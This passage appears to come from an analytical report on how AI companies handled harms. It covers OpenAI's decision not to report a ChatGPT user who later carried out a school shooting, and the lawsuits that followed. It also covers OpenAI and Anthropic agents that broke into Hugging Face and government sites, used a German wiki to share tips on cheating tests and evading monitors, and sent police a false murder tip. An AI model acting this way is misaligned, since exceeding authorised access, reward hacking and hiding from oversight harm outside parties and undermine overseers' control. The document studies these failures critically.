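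Cases that suggest serious real-world harm go to a smaller group, which investigates them at greater length under set criteria. OpenAI notifies the police when it concludes that someone poses an imminent and credible risk to others. For most bans for violence, it notifies only the user.

People outside the company can also report a user, according to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation*. That channel matters to people who never use ChatGPT but could be hurt by someone who does. In a separate lawsuit, a woman alleges that OpenAI called her report about a user "extremely serious and troubling" but never followed up, and that the user went on to make death threats.

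OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* says "a small team" reviews threats to others. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* reports that a "tiny group" had to go through millions of messages and could not keep up. Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* reports that in 2025 OpenAI's investigators looked for fraud, foreign influence operations and child abuse material, but did not yet search for signs of self-harm or psychological distress.

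A shortage of reviewers does not explain OpenAI's decision in June 2025 not to report Van Rootselaar, though it could easily cause a company to miss a threat. The software flagged her messages, people read them, and the company closed her account, all many months before the attack. More reviewers applying the same threshold would probably have made the same decision, but they might have had time to check whether she came back.

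### The second account

After the ban, the shooter evaded OpenAI's systems for stopping banned users from opening new accounts. The company discovered her second account only after the police had published her name, according to CFJC Today's *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter evaded ban with second ChatGPT account* (2026). CIPPIC, a Canadian technology-law clinic, says she used various accounts after the ban.

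The ban was meant to keep ChatGPT from helping her, but it did nothing about the danger she posed to other people. A ban can also make that danger harder to see, because it warns the user that someone is watching and cuts the link between the user's old messages and any new ones.

According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), OpenAI says ChatGPT refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times. The company accuses the plaintiffs of quoting the conversations selectively and disputes their claim that updates in autumn 2025 made it easier for her to get violent content.

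The refusals are good evidence that ChatGPT did not simply do as she asked, although they do not show what it told her the rest of the time. They also weaken OpenAI's position, because software could easily have counted 1,800 refusals to one person, and that number should have brought her back to a reviewer's attention, even though a single refusal is weak evidence about a person when ChatGPT also turns down clumsy jokes and dark fiction.

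### Disclosure, apology and new rules

OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the shooting, as *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT* (2026) reports. The provincial government says OpenAI met its officials the day after the shooting, at a meeting arranged beforehand, and did not mention the shooter's ChatGPT account. The day after that meeting, the company asked the province how to reach the RCMP.

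The people at that meeting may not yet have known about the account. If they did, they made much the same mistake as Cruise's staff, who briefed California officials without mentioning that a car had dragged a woman. The request for contact details also suggests that OpenAI had no established contact with the police there, which a company needs before an emergency.

The public learned of the ban about ten days after the shooting, from reports such as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026). Barrientos reports in *Did OpenAI Staff Know About Mass Shooter's Plans?* that Canada's government summoned OpenAI's leaders. On 26 February Ann O'Leary, the company's vice-president for global policy, announced "immediate steps".

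Altman later apologised to the town, writing that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", DW reported. Altman's apology was more specific than Facebook's admission about Myanmar because he named the action the company should have taken.

By late April OpenAI had made its criteria for contacting the police more flexible. A user no longer has to state the target, means and timing of an attack before staff can judge the risk to be imminent and credible. This is an improvement, since few people planning an attack will tell a chatbot all three. Experts in mental health and behaviour also help with difficult cases. But staff must still judge the risk to be imminent, which is hard to do when an attack is eight months away.

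The company also has options short of calling the police. In autumn 2025, after banning Van Rootselaar, it introduced parental controls that can alert parents if a teenager with a linked account shows signs of acute distress. In April it said adults would soon be able to name a trusted contact. Someone has to set up both tools in advance, and a person who intends to harm others has little reason to do so.

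OpenAI also began giving ChatGPT short summaries of safety-related context. In its own tests, the company reported a 52% improvement in how safely the model responded in cases of possible harm to others. Safer replies may keep a chatbot from helping an attacker, but they do not alert anyone to the threat.

### Forty-one lawsuits

Families of the victims began suing OpenAI in April 2026 and had filed seven lawsuits by the end of the summer. Chiang (2026) reports in *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* that staff and students who had been at the school filed another 30 in September. The province and the local school district also sued, and by November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits in all.

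Eby blamed OpenAI for the 30 new lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). He was not neutral, since his government was already planning to join the litigation. Still, mediation might have brought the families money and answers much sooner than a trial. OpenAI could have taken part without accepting liability, as Wells Fargo did when it offered its customers mediation while denying that it had broken the law.

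The province wants compensation for costs such as a replacement school and mental health care. It has also asked for a court order changing how OpenAI handles conversations that could lead to violence. The UN calls this kind of remedy a guarantee of non-repetition, and it could also protect people outside Tumbler Ridge.

OpenAI has fought the cases on several grounds. In September it filed dozens of motions to dismiss them (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). It argued that British Columbia was a better place to hear them than California, where the company is based. The individual plaintiffs replied that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. They added that moving the cases could reduce what families recover, because British Columbia's wrongful death rules could leave some with little more than funeral costs.

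On 18 November OpenAI and Altman asked the court to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. McIntyre reports that they argued that the US Constitution protects conversations with chatbots as it protects books and video games, and that they had no duty to warn the police. Character.AI made a similar argument about speech, and a judge declined to accept it at an early stage. The speech argument seems weaker here, at least for the failure to warn the police, because OpenAI's decision not to call them was not part of a conversation with ChatGPT.

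OpenAI also tried to keep the conversations secret. On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley refused to seal them as a whole, saying that the company had not shown why secrecy outweighed the public interest (Faisal, 2026, *Judge Orders OpenAI to Release Tumbler Ridge Shooter's ChatGPT Logs*). She ordered their release on 8 December. Tactical advice, guidance on making weapons and some identifying details will stay secret at the plaintiffs' request. The messages may show how specific the threat was in June 2025, which each side has so far described to suit its own case. The request to dismiss the lawsuits was still pending in early December.

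Altman's apology is consistent with the company's defence, because a person can regret an omission that the law permitted. But under the UN Guiding Principles a company can owe a remedy without being legally liable, and Altman has said what OpenAI should have done. OpenAI therefore has a strong reason to offer the families some remedy now, whatever the court decides about its legal duty.

### The comparison with therapists

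Mark Stacey, one of the plaintiffs, whose wife died at the school, argues that OpenAI had a duty like the one California imposes on psychotherapists. That duty comes from the case of a student at the University of California, Berkeley, who told a psychologist in 1969 that he intended to kill a young woman, Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist told the campus police, who questioned the student and let him go. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and he killed her. In 1976 California's Supreme Court held that therapists must take reasonable care to protect a person their patient threatens.

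Stacey says ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That is true, but the psychologist could have helped Tarasoff because he knew about the threat to her and she did not, rather than because he had a licence. OpenAI's reviewers were in a similar position.

OpenAI has a better argument, which is that a reviewer knows less than a therapist. A therapist meets a patient in person, often over months, and can ask whether a threat is serious, while a reviewer reads text from a stranger who may be writing fiction. The therapist's duty also concerns a readily identifiable victim, and Van Rootselaar's messages may not have identified one. A court could still require a company to call the police when the company cannot tell whom to warn, but that would extend the old rule.

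A law could require companies to report threats without requiring them to search for them, by applying only when a company's own staff have read a conversation and concluded that the threat is credible. OpenAI has also denied a duty to warn in a lawsuit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. If no employee had read his messages, this narrower duty would not cover that case. But the duty would give companies a reason to read fewer conversations, so lawmakers might have to combine it with a minimum standard of review.

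### Privacy and mistaken reports

Many ChatGPT users were angry when they learned in 2025 that OpenAI might pass conversations to the police. Futurism quoted a public defender, Stephen Hardwick, who worried about lawyers because they often write about crimes for their clients. Techdirt argued that demands to hold AI companies liable for suicides had led OpenAI to spy on its users. On that view, companies will read and report more private conversations as their liability for missed threats grows.

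A mistaken report can do serious harm. OpenAI has said it avoids excessive reporting partly because a police visit can be distressing. Officers who expect a gunman may arrive with weapons drawn, and a frightened or mentally ill person may react badly. Automating the reports would remove the human check, and AI models can make mistakes. A Claude model, for example, sent the police a false tip about a murder.

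People may also stop confiding in a chatbot if they think it will report them. Someone who has violent thoughts but doesn't intend to act on them may need to talk about them, and ChatGPT can suggest professional help only to people who still talk to it. Therapists have worked under a duty to protect for decades and people still see them, but their patients usually know the limits of confidentiality from the start. An AI company could explain just as clearly when it would report a user.

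Privacy is a stronger objection to reading more conversations than to reporting one that staff have already read. By June 2025 OpenAI had already intruded on Van Rootselaar's privacy by reading her conversations, without making the pupils at her former school any safer.

### What a looser threshold would cost

A hypothetical example shows why companies hesitate to report more people. Suppose reviewers read 100,000 flagged accounts in a year, and ten belong to people who will later attack someone. With a strict threshold, the reviewers report four of those ten people and about 100 harmless users. A looser threshold would lead them to report eight of the ten, but also about 2,000 harmless users.

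| Result in the hypothetical year | Strict threshold | Looser threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous users reported | 4 | 8 |
| Dangerous users missed | 6 | 2 |
| Harmless users reported | About 100 | About 2,000 |
| Correct reports | 1 in 26 | 1 in 251 |

The looser threshold produces far more false reports than real ones, even though it spares 98% of harmless users, because harmless users outnumber dangerous ones by almost 10,000 to one. It finds four more dangerous people than the stricter threshold but produces about 1,900 more false reports, or 475 for each extra person found. If the police can stop only half of the attacks they hear about, that is 950 more false reports for each additional attack prevented.

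Whether that is too many depends on what a report leads to. Most people would probably accept 950 discreet checks of gun records to prevent one school shooting, but far fewer would accept 950 armed visits. The police would also have to find eight real threats among about 2,000 reports, and might stop taking the reports seriously.

The result also depends on whether users keep confiding in the chatbot. If the looser threshold led five of the ten dangerous users to stop, reviewers would report only four of the ten, no more than under the strict threshold, and would still report about 2,000 harmless people.

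A company can improve on both thresholds by checking the cases again before it calls the police. Suppose specialists in violence spend an hour on each of the 2,008 cases that meet the looser threshold, and clear 90% of the harmless users but only 10% of the dangerous ones. The police would receive about 200 false reports, twice as many as under the strict threshold, but the company would report seven of the ten dangerous people instead of four. The reviews would take about 2,000 hours, roughly a year's work for one full-time employee.

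## OpenAI and Anthropic: AI agents that acted on other people's systems

A year after OpenAI staff decided not to tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge shooter, their colleagues received a warning about the company's own AI agents. These are programs that use a language model to carry out long tasks, such as writing software or filling in forms on websites. On 27 June 2026, an alert drew staff's attention to a test of the agents' hacking skills, and they advised that it could continue. In July, OpenAI agents that were being tested broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data.

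In 2026, agents from OpenAI and its rival Anthropic disturbed a volunteer's website, government agencies in Australia and the police in Philadelphia. The harm was far smaller than in Tumbler Ridge. None of those affected had asked an AI system to do anything, and some might never have learned what had happened unless the company told them. It therefore mattered a great deal how soon each company noticed what its agents had done, and how soon it told anyone.

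### Who knew, and who could have stopped the tests

On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report on the break-in and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Most of the dates below come from these two documents. The last column is partly inferred from OpenAI's later statement that it is writing clearer rules about who can stop a test.

| Date (2026) | What happened | Who knew | Who could have stopped it |
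|---|---|---|---|
| Late May | An agent exchanges messages with other agents and reaches the internet, both against the rules | One internal team | That team, or the people running the model |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to a hacking test; they advise that stopping it is not required | On-call response staff | The same staff, and those running the test |
| 5 July | After an outage, staff find that agents have taken over an internal service, and open a security incident | Security responders and their leaders | The same people, who take the service offline |
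| 7 July | Hacking tests resume after repairs | Those who approved the restart | Those who approved the restart |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Apparently nobody at OpenAI | Hugging Face, once it detected the intrusion |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it | The public | OpenAI, if it had checked its own tests |
| 19 July | An alert shows unusual activity in OpenAI's systems | OpenAI's security staff | The same staff, who begin stopping the tests |
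| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion and tells Hugging Face | Both companies | OpenAI, which blocks the test completely |
| 21 July | OpenAI admits its part in public | Everyone | Not applicable |

The decision of 27 June is easier to defend than the restart on 7 July. In June the staff were watching a test designed to make models hack, so some alarming activity was normal. By 5 July they had evidence that agents had taken control of a real company system. They fixed the flaws they had found and let the tests continue on 7 July, but by 8 July agents were back on the internet.

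According to OpenAI, the leaders handling the July incident did not realise that agents had been passing messages to one another, or what that meant. But the internal team had seen such messages in late May, and the staff who investigated the June alert had found them too. So at least two groups at the company had information that the people deciding about the restart needed. The UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights had described much the same problem a year earlier.

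The agents exploited previously unknown software flaws, so OpenAI probably could not have predicted their exact route. But it could have predicted that agents which had already reached the internet and taken over an internal service would try something similar again. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concluded that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. In the shorter of its two accounts, OpenAI admits a mistake, saying that early signals "should have triggered an earlier response". Its technical report says only that they "could have".

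Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, reported it to law enforcement and announced it on 16 July. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's data was safe. Hugging Face had described an attack by a swarm of AI agents, and OpenAI had been running hacking tests with AI agents that week, so OpenAI had good reason to ask whether the agents were its own. It found out because the agents had also attacked its internal systems, which set off the alert of 19 July. On 20 July, OpenAI staff found Hugging Face credentials in files the agents had saved, and Hugging Face recognised two of the credentials as ones it had already replaced.

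From then on OpenAI moved quickly, telling Hugging Face the same day and the public a day later. Cruise, by contrast, had not told the public about the dragging before *Forbes* reported it. Containment took longer. By 23 July OpenAI staff reported having shut down everything running on the model family mainly responsible, but on 29 July they found and stopped another version.

### What Hugging Face and the others received

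In its first public statement, OpenAI (2026) thanked Hugging Face for its "rapid and close collaboration" but did not apologise. Hugging Face, the victim of the break-in, had already published its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), in which it apologised to its users for any disruption and advised them to replace their access tokens and check their accounts.

OpenAI did offer useful help, although it came after Hugging Face had contained the attack. Hugging Face had first tried to analyse the attack's more than 17,000 recorded events with commercial AI models, but their safety filters blocked the requests because they could not distinguish a company investigating an attack from an attacker. Hugging Face used a freely downloadable model instead. OpenAI then admitted it to a programme that lets trusted security teams use OpenAI's models for defence.

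The agents had also affected other people. On 28 July OpenAI reported that its agents had used four accounts on four other services during the Hugging Face incident, and a few more accounts in other tests. It said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly. That may not be enough for the people whose accounts the agents used, because they depend on the service to pass the message on.

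Compensation is the weakest part of the response. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to build cyber defences, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for 'radical transparency' in wake of OpenAI attack*. He also asked OpenAI to publish the details of the attack, which it largely did a month later. When OpenAI described its response in August, it listed changes to security, training and monitoring, but no payment to Hugging Face or anyone else.

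Hugging Face may not want to press for a remedy. The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* quotes Delangue as believing there was "no malicious intent", and the two companies have reasons to keep working together. But under the UN Guiding Principles, a company that causes harm owes a remedy whatever it intended. Hugging Face's software had flaws, and some users had left their credentials exposed in public, but neither fact entitled anyone to break in. Hugging Face had to rebuild compromised machines and hire outside specialists, and it presumably has the invoices and records of staff hours, so the cost would be unusually easy to calculate.

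### Stopping a test when in doubt

OpenAI paused part of the training of its newest models and moved staff to safety and security work. Its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. A pause costs a company money and delays its work, so it is better evidence of a change in priorities than a promise is.

OpenAI also traced much of the cause to the test itself. Its models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and these made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with one another during the incident. When a task seemed impossible, agents kept trying and started looking for the answers elsewhere. OpenAI calls this reward hacking, which means earning a high score in a way the designers did not intend. As a corrective action (a change meant to remove the cause of an incident), OpenAI is training its models to stop safely or ask for help when they cannot complete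 a task.

A second cause was that OpenAI had not turned on its best safeguards. It already used software to read the reasoning that many of its models write down as they work, but did not run it on these tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be too optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after learning what had happened, but even an imperfect monitor would have been better than none.

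The most important reform concerns who acts on an alert. OpenAI had an AI Safety Incident Response Plan before July. Incident response covers everything from the first warning to the end of the immediate harm. OpenAI is now adding rules for agents that go beyond what people asked of them. The rules will define which behaviour staff must report upwards, which teams must respond, and who may pause a test, notify affected parties or approve a restart. Defining who may approve a restart addresses the mistake of 7 July, provided that person sees what other teams have found.

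For the most severe alerts, responders now have 30 minutes from the moment they are called to establish that the alert is false. If they cannot, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Under this rule, staff would have needed a reason to continue the test on 27 June, which they let run because they saw no need to stop it.

An example shows why this is reasonable. Suppose OpenAI receives 100 severe alerts in a year and only one is real. Responders clear 80 of the 99 false alerts within half an hour. The other 19 each stop a test for a day, so the company loses 19 days of testing and stops one break-in. Pausing a test harms nobody outside the company, unlike mistakenly reporting a ChatGPT user to the police, so OpenAI can accept many more false alarms for pauses than for police reports.

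The rule still depends on people and software correctly identifying severe alerts. The June alert might not have qualified, and in August OpenAI was still defining its severity levels. Staff under pressure to finish a test may also be tempted to declare an alert false. Similarly, Anthropic found that reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty tasks in its training as false alarms. OpenAI plans to build automatic shutdowns for serious cases, which would reduce the temptation to dismiss alerts.

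Monitoring may also become harder. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI found the written reasoning of its next model, Astra, substantially less informative about possible misbehaviour. If models' reasoning reveals less of what they are doing, the 30-minute period may never start.

### What the outside reviewers could examine

OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and one from Redwood Research, a safety research group. It let them publish their own report, which few companies in the earlier cases allowed outsiders to do. But Nolan reports that OpenAI set the terms, limited the review to roughly the week of the break-in and gave the researchers only a few days at its offices. The review also left out the agents' attack on OpenAI's own systems, which continued after that week.

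The reviewers studied how the models behaved. A review of one week in July could reveal little about why a team's discovery in May went no further, or why staff let a test continue in June. Those human decisions matter most for preventing a repeat. Quinn Emanuel was working for Cruise, the company it investigated, but its lawyers reconstructed almost minute by minute who there knew what.

David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told *Fortune* that METR's access is entirely at OpenAI's discretion, which gives METR a reason to stay on good terms with the company. He wanted dozens of independent investigators with as much time and access as they needed. Doing that for every incident would be slow and expensive, but a break-in at another company is a good candidate for such an investigation. Even a smaller team could have learned much more if it had been allowed to start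 with the events of May.

### The wiki incident

OpenAI had not told the public about another incident when it was preparing its August report. Starting on 24 May, AI agents took over DseWiki, a largely dormant German-language website about programming that anyone could edit. They used it to exchange tips on cheating in tests and hiding from human monitors, and made more than 15,000 edits. A moderator began deleting the pages on 2 June, and the agents responded by making backup copies, according to a timeline by the software developer Simon Willison.

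Independent researchers discovered the pages in late August. Seetharaman and Satter reported in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring* (Reuters, 4 September) that OpenAI officials had known about the incident for weeks and kept it quiet while they dealt with the Hugging Face break-in. Four people told the reporters that some investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation.

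Some people at OpenAI may have known much earlier. The edits stopped abruptly on 22 June, apart from a brief return in July, and the researchers found that visitors linked to OpenAI had looked at the site. They took this as a sign that employees had noticed the agents and shut them down. If so, somebody at the company knew by 22 June, five days before the alert of 27 June, that agents were misusing an outside website. The edits may also have stopped because the test ended, and OpenAI did not say when it learned of the incident.

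OpenAI confirmed what it called the "wiki incident" only after the Reuters report. It said the episode resembled others it had already disclosed, and that the AI industry had no standard for disclosing such behaviour. This response has some merit, because models misbehave constantly in tests, mostly in trivial ways, and publishing every case would make the important ones hard to find. OpenAI promised to publish a framework for reporting such incidents.

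But OpenAI could have written to the owners of the affected websites without waiting for an industry standard or deciding what to tell the press. Reuters later reported that Helmut Leitner, who hosts DseWiki and five other affected wikis, had not heard from the company. The site's operator had spent hours cleaning up. The harm was small, and OpenAI could have offered the obvious remedy right away: an apology, an explanation and payment for the lost time.

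The European Commission confirmed on 7 September that OpenAI had sent it a report about the wiki, but would not say when. US Representative Pat Ryan said that after the Hugging Face break-in, he and a colleague had asked OpenAI whether it knew of similar cases, and that it had refused to answer.

### The apology to Australia

After July, OpenAI searched the records of its past training and tests for other incidents. By mid-August it had learned that in June its agents had broken into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance system. The agents did not reach any individual's medical records, according to *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* (Smalley and Greig, 2026). OpenAI notified the agency on 10 September by emailing a general inbox. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced the breach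 on 23 September and called it "obviously unacceptable".

OpenAI said it took four weeks because it wanted to give the government a full account. Wells Fargo could have said the same about its growing count of wrongly refused borrowers. An early report is useful even though it will usually contain errors. An agency that knows only that somebody has entered its portal can already fix the vulnerability, preserve its records and look for other damage. It can't do any of this if the company investigates first and tells it later.

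OpenAI eventually apologized, writing in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026) that it should have handled its response better. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October that "it is better to inform even with partial information", as Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports. He also said the company should use every appropriate channel to inform more than one part of a government.

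OpenAI's response plan gave responders 30 minutes to deal with a severe alert but set no comparable deadline for telling the people harmed. OpenAI already knew about the Australian breach when it published its reforms on 26 August. Those reforms included deciding who would coordinate notices to affected parties "where appropriate", but the Medicare agency heard nothing for another 15 days.

Kwon agreed at the inquiry that the agency might never have discovered the breach without OpenAI's email. The company deserves some credit for searching and for telling the agency at all. If governments punish a late confession as harshly as concealment, other companies may decide not to look. Australia is considering a duty to report such incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic both told the inquiry they would welcome one. A duty would remove some of the temptation, because keeping quiet would be illegal.

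Agents had also entered websites of the crime statistics bureau in New South Wales and the health department in Victoria. OpenAI decided that a fourth incident, at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, was not serious enough to meet its criterion for disclosure, because what the agents did seemed consistent with public access. That may be right, but OpenAI was judging the conduct of its own agents, and an agency that receives a short notice can check for itself.

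By October OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. It was spending over $500,000 a day on the search, in which staff used AI models to help review about 50 petabytes of data. One hour of that spending, more than $20,000, would probably have compensated the wiki's operator several times over.

Besides apologising to Australia, OpenAI promised to fund better cyber defences and set up a local response task force, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI apologises for Australian government website hack, pledges to rebuild trust* (2026). These promises are closer to a guarantee of non-repetition than to compensation, and OpenAI made them to a national government that had complained publicly. OpenAI also changed its research systems so that agents in them now see stored copies of web pages, which they cannot break into, instead of the live internet.

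### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI on 16 November. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, began investigating after the attack on Hugging Face. Bonta now says the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because of OpenAI's poor security practices. The state also accuses OpenAI of misleading the public about how unsafe its products are. It alleges that the company acknowledged more than 80 loss-of-control incidents to investigators but had disclosed only 27.

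If those figures are correct, the public had heard of at most about a third of the incidents. The numbers alone do not measure how serious the others were. Some may have been near misses that could have caused serious harm, and others may have been as minor as an agent opening a page it was told to avoid. Telling an affected organisation is also different from telling the public, and OpenAI had contacted more than 100 organisations by the time of the lawsuit. The state's figure would be much more damaging if people harmed in the undisclosed incidents had not been told either.

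OpenAI had stated its position on both accusations before the lawsuit. It attributed the models' behaviour to "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", namely impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages that drew other agents away from their goals. It also said that the industry lacked a standard for disclosure. The first argument helps explain the agents' behaviour, but it fits poorly with the company's admission that earlier signals should have led to an earlier response. Whether the break-in was legally foreseeable is a separate question for the court.

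### Anthropic's search, and a false tip about a murder

OpenAI's admission in July prompted Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, to check its own tests. On 30 July it reported three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. An outside partner had built the tests and left them connected to the internet by mistake, although Claude had been told in its instructions that it had no connection. Anthropic admitted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that its earlier security work had overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all".

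Anthropic used automated monitors to search transcripts, which record what a model read, wrote and did. It eventually scanned 481 million and found four models that had reached the open internet, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The company said it had notified everyone affected. It also paused its partners' hacking tests, and briefly its own, while it built software that blocks escape attempts before a model can carry them out.

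A search of this size can still miss a great deal, because a monitor finds only what people set it up to detect. For example, a monitor that checks each transcript for unauthorized internet access will flag a model that escapes from a closed test, but not one that has permission to browse and uses that access to lie to a stranger.

On 18 July, during a test, Claude Haiku 4.5 posed as a person who knew about an unsolved homicide and sent a false tip through the Philadelphia police's website. The tip went to a spam folder (Wilson, 2026, *AI-generated homicide tip to Philadelphia police went to spam folder*). Anthropic told the police about the tip on 7 October (CBS News, 2026, *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*), 81 days after Claude sent it. The police called the delay of more than two months in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

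This was a near miss because the spam filter caught the tip. If a detective had read it, the police might have wasted days on it, questioned an innocent person or given the victim's family false hope. The family could not have known that a machine had invented the new lead. Anthropic could have predicted this kind of harm, since an agent that can browse real websites can also submit real forms, including ones that go to the police.

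Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) two days after telling the police. Besides sending sensitive forms, Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, accessed data that required a fee or an access token, and worked around limits on its browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to US federal, state and local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. The company judged that the incidents had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than those it had reported in the summer.

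Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Both are good reasons, at least until the organisations repair the flaws. But without the names, outsiders cannot check whether "minimal" is accurate. People who use those websites cannot ask what happened either, so they depend on the agency to tell them.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company also suspended live internet access in its internal evaluations. OpenAI had made a similar change. Cutting off access is strong containment because it works even against behaviour that nobody has thought of. But Anthropic had said in August that some tests may need the internet, and a model may behave differently on real websites. For tests that involve filling in forms, engineers can build a copy of the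 page that doesn't send the answers anywhere.

The four incidents in which the dates are clearest show how differently the two companies treated the people affected.

| Affected party | When the agents acted | When the company knew | When it told them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 20 July |
| Operator and host of DseWiki | 24 May to early July | Weeks before 4 September, possibly in June | The host had heard nothing when Reuters asked |
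| Australia's Medicare agency | June | Mid-August | 10 September |
| Philadelphia police | 18 July | By 7 October | 7 October |

OpenAI responded fastest to Hugging Face, which had already made the attack public, and slowest to a volunteer-run wiki that had little power to complain. The severity of the break-in explains some of this difference, as does Hugging Face's ability to confirm the link within hours. But the wiki needed a fast response more, because its operator had only the delete button, while Hugging Face's security team had found and stopped the intrusion without help.

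In Philadelphia, much of the delay may have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. A rule requiring faster notices would not have shortened that part of the delay. The company would have had to check in July what its agents were submitting to real websites, or keep them off those websites.

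## What the law requires when a harm was not foreseen

OpenAI and Anthropic largely chose when to tell the people their agents had affected. Companies have less choice about compensation, because a court can order them to pay. Whether a court will do so for an unforeseen harm depends largely on whether liability is based on the company's conduct or on the safety of its product.

### One kitchen fire under two rules

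Suppose a company sells an oven with an AI voice assistant. The assistant mistakes a line from a film on television for a command and turns the oven on. A tea towel catches fire, and the owner burns her hand putting it out.

Under negligence law, the oven's owner must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her injury. California's general rule makes people responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill", according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025). Reasonable care depends on what the company could have foreseen. If engineers already knew that televisions can set off voice assistants, a careful company would have tested the oven next to one, and the owner would probably win. She would probably lose if the fault appeared only in a combination of circumstances that no sensible test would have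 included.

Courts generally ask whether the kind of harm was foreseeable, not whether the exact chain of events was. Calling a crash an "insane hypothetical", as Cruise's staff did, would therefore be a weak defence in court.

Under strict product liability, by contrast, the owner must show that the oven was defective and that the defect injured her. An oven that turns itself on at night is less safe than people have a right to expect. She would therefore win in both versions of the story, however carefully the company had tested the oven, unless the law makes an exception for defects that nobody could have found.

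Even under strict liability, many US states require someone who claims that a product's design was defective to show that the risk was foreseeable and that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced it, so the owner might lose the second version there too. US courts also haven't settled which AI systems are products, though the judge in Megan Garcia's case against Character.AI treated the app as a product and let claims about its design go ahead.

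### The EU's Product Liability Directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, applies strict liability to software. It covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026, while older products remain under a 1985 directive. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the new directive into national law.

The preamble to the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) treats AI systems as products, even when people use them over the internet, and their developers as manufacturers. Free, open-source software developed outside a business is exempt. If an update or continued learning substantially changes an AI system in 2027, the system may count as a new product and fall under the directive, even if it launched in 2025.

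A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people have a right to expect or that the law requires. For a product meant to prevent harm, such as a smoke alarm, courts also consider whether it served that purpose. A failure to act can therefore be a defect. If a company sells schools a program meant to detect messages about suicide, and the program misses an obvious one, the program may be defective.

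The directive covers only some kinds of harm, and only harm to people, so a company such as Hugging Face could not use it.

| Harm | Covered? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Yes | A driverless car drags a pedestrian |
| Psychological harm | Only if medically recognised | A teenager needs treatment for depression after using a companion chatbot |
| Damage to property | Yes, unless the owner uses it only for work | An AI-controlled oven burns down a kitchen |
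| Destroyed or corrupted data | Yes, unless the owner uses it for work | An AI agent deletes a family's photographs |
| Purely financial loss | Not by itself | A bank's software wrongly refuses a loan modification |
| Discrimination | Not by itself | Hiring software rejects applicants because of their ethnicity |
| Violation of privacy | Not by itself | A chatbot reveals a user's medical history |

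The last three rows include many of the rights that AI systems are most likely to violate. People can still sue under discrimination or data protection law, but the directive's easier rules of proof do not apply to those claims. In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law that would have eased proof in AI cases based on fault, including some discrimination cases, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. There is a reasonable argument for keeping discrimination separate, since "safety" is an odd standard for judging a biased loan decision. But as a result, a person refused a job by software because of her ethnicity has a harder case to prove than a person with a burnt hand.

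The directive also excludes information, such as the contents of an e-book. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful reply is information or the behaviour of a defective product.

### Defects that nobody could have found

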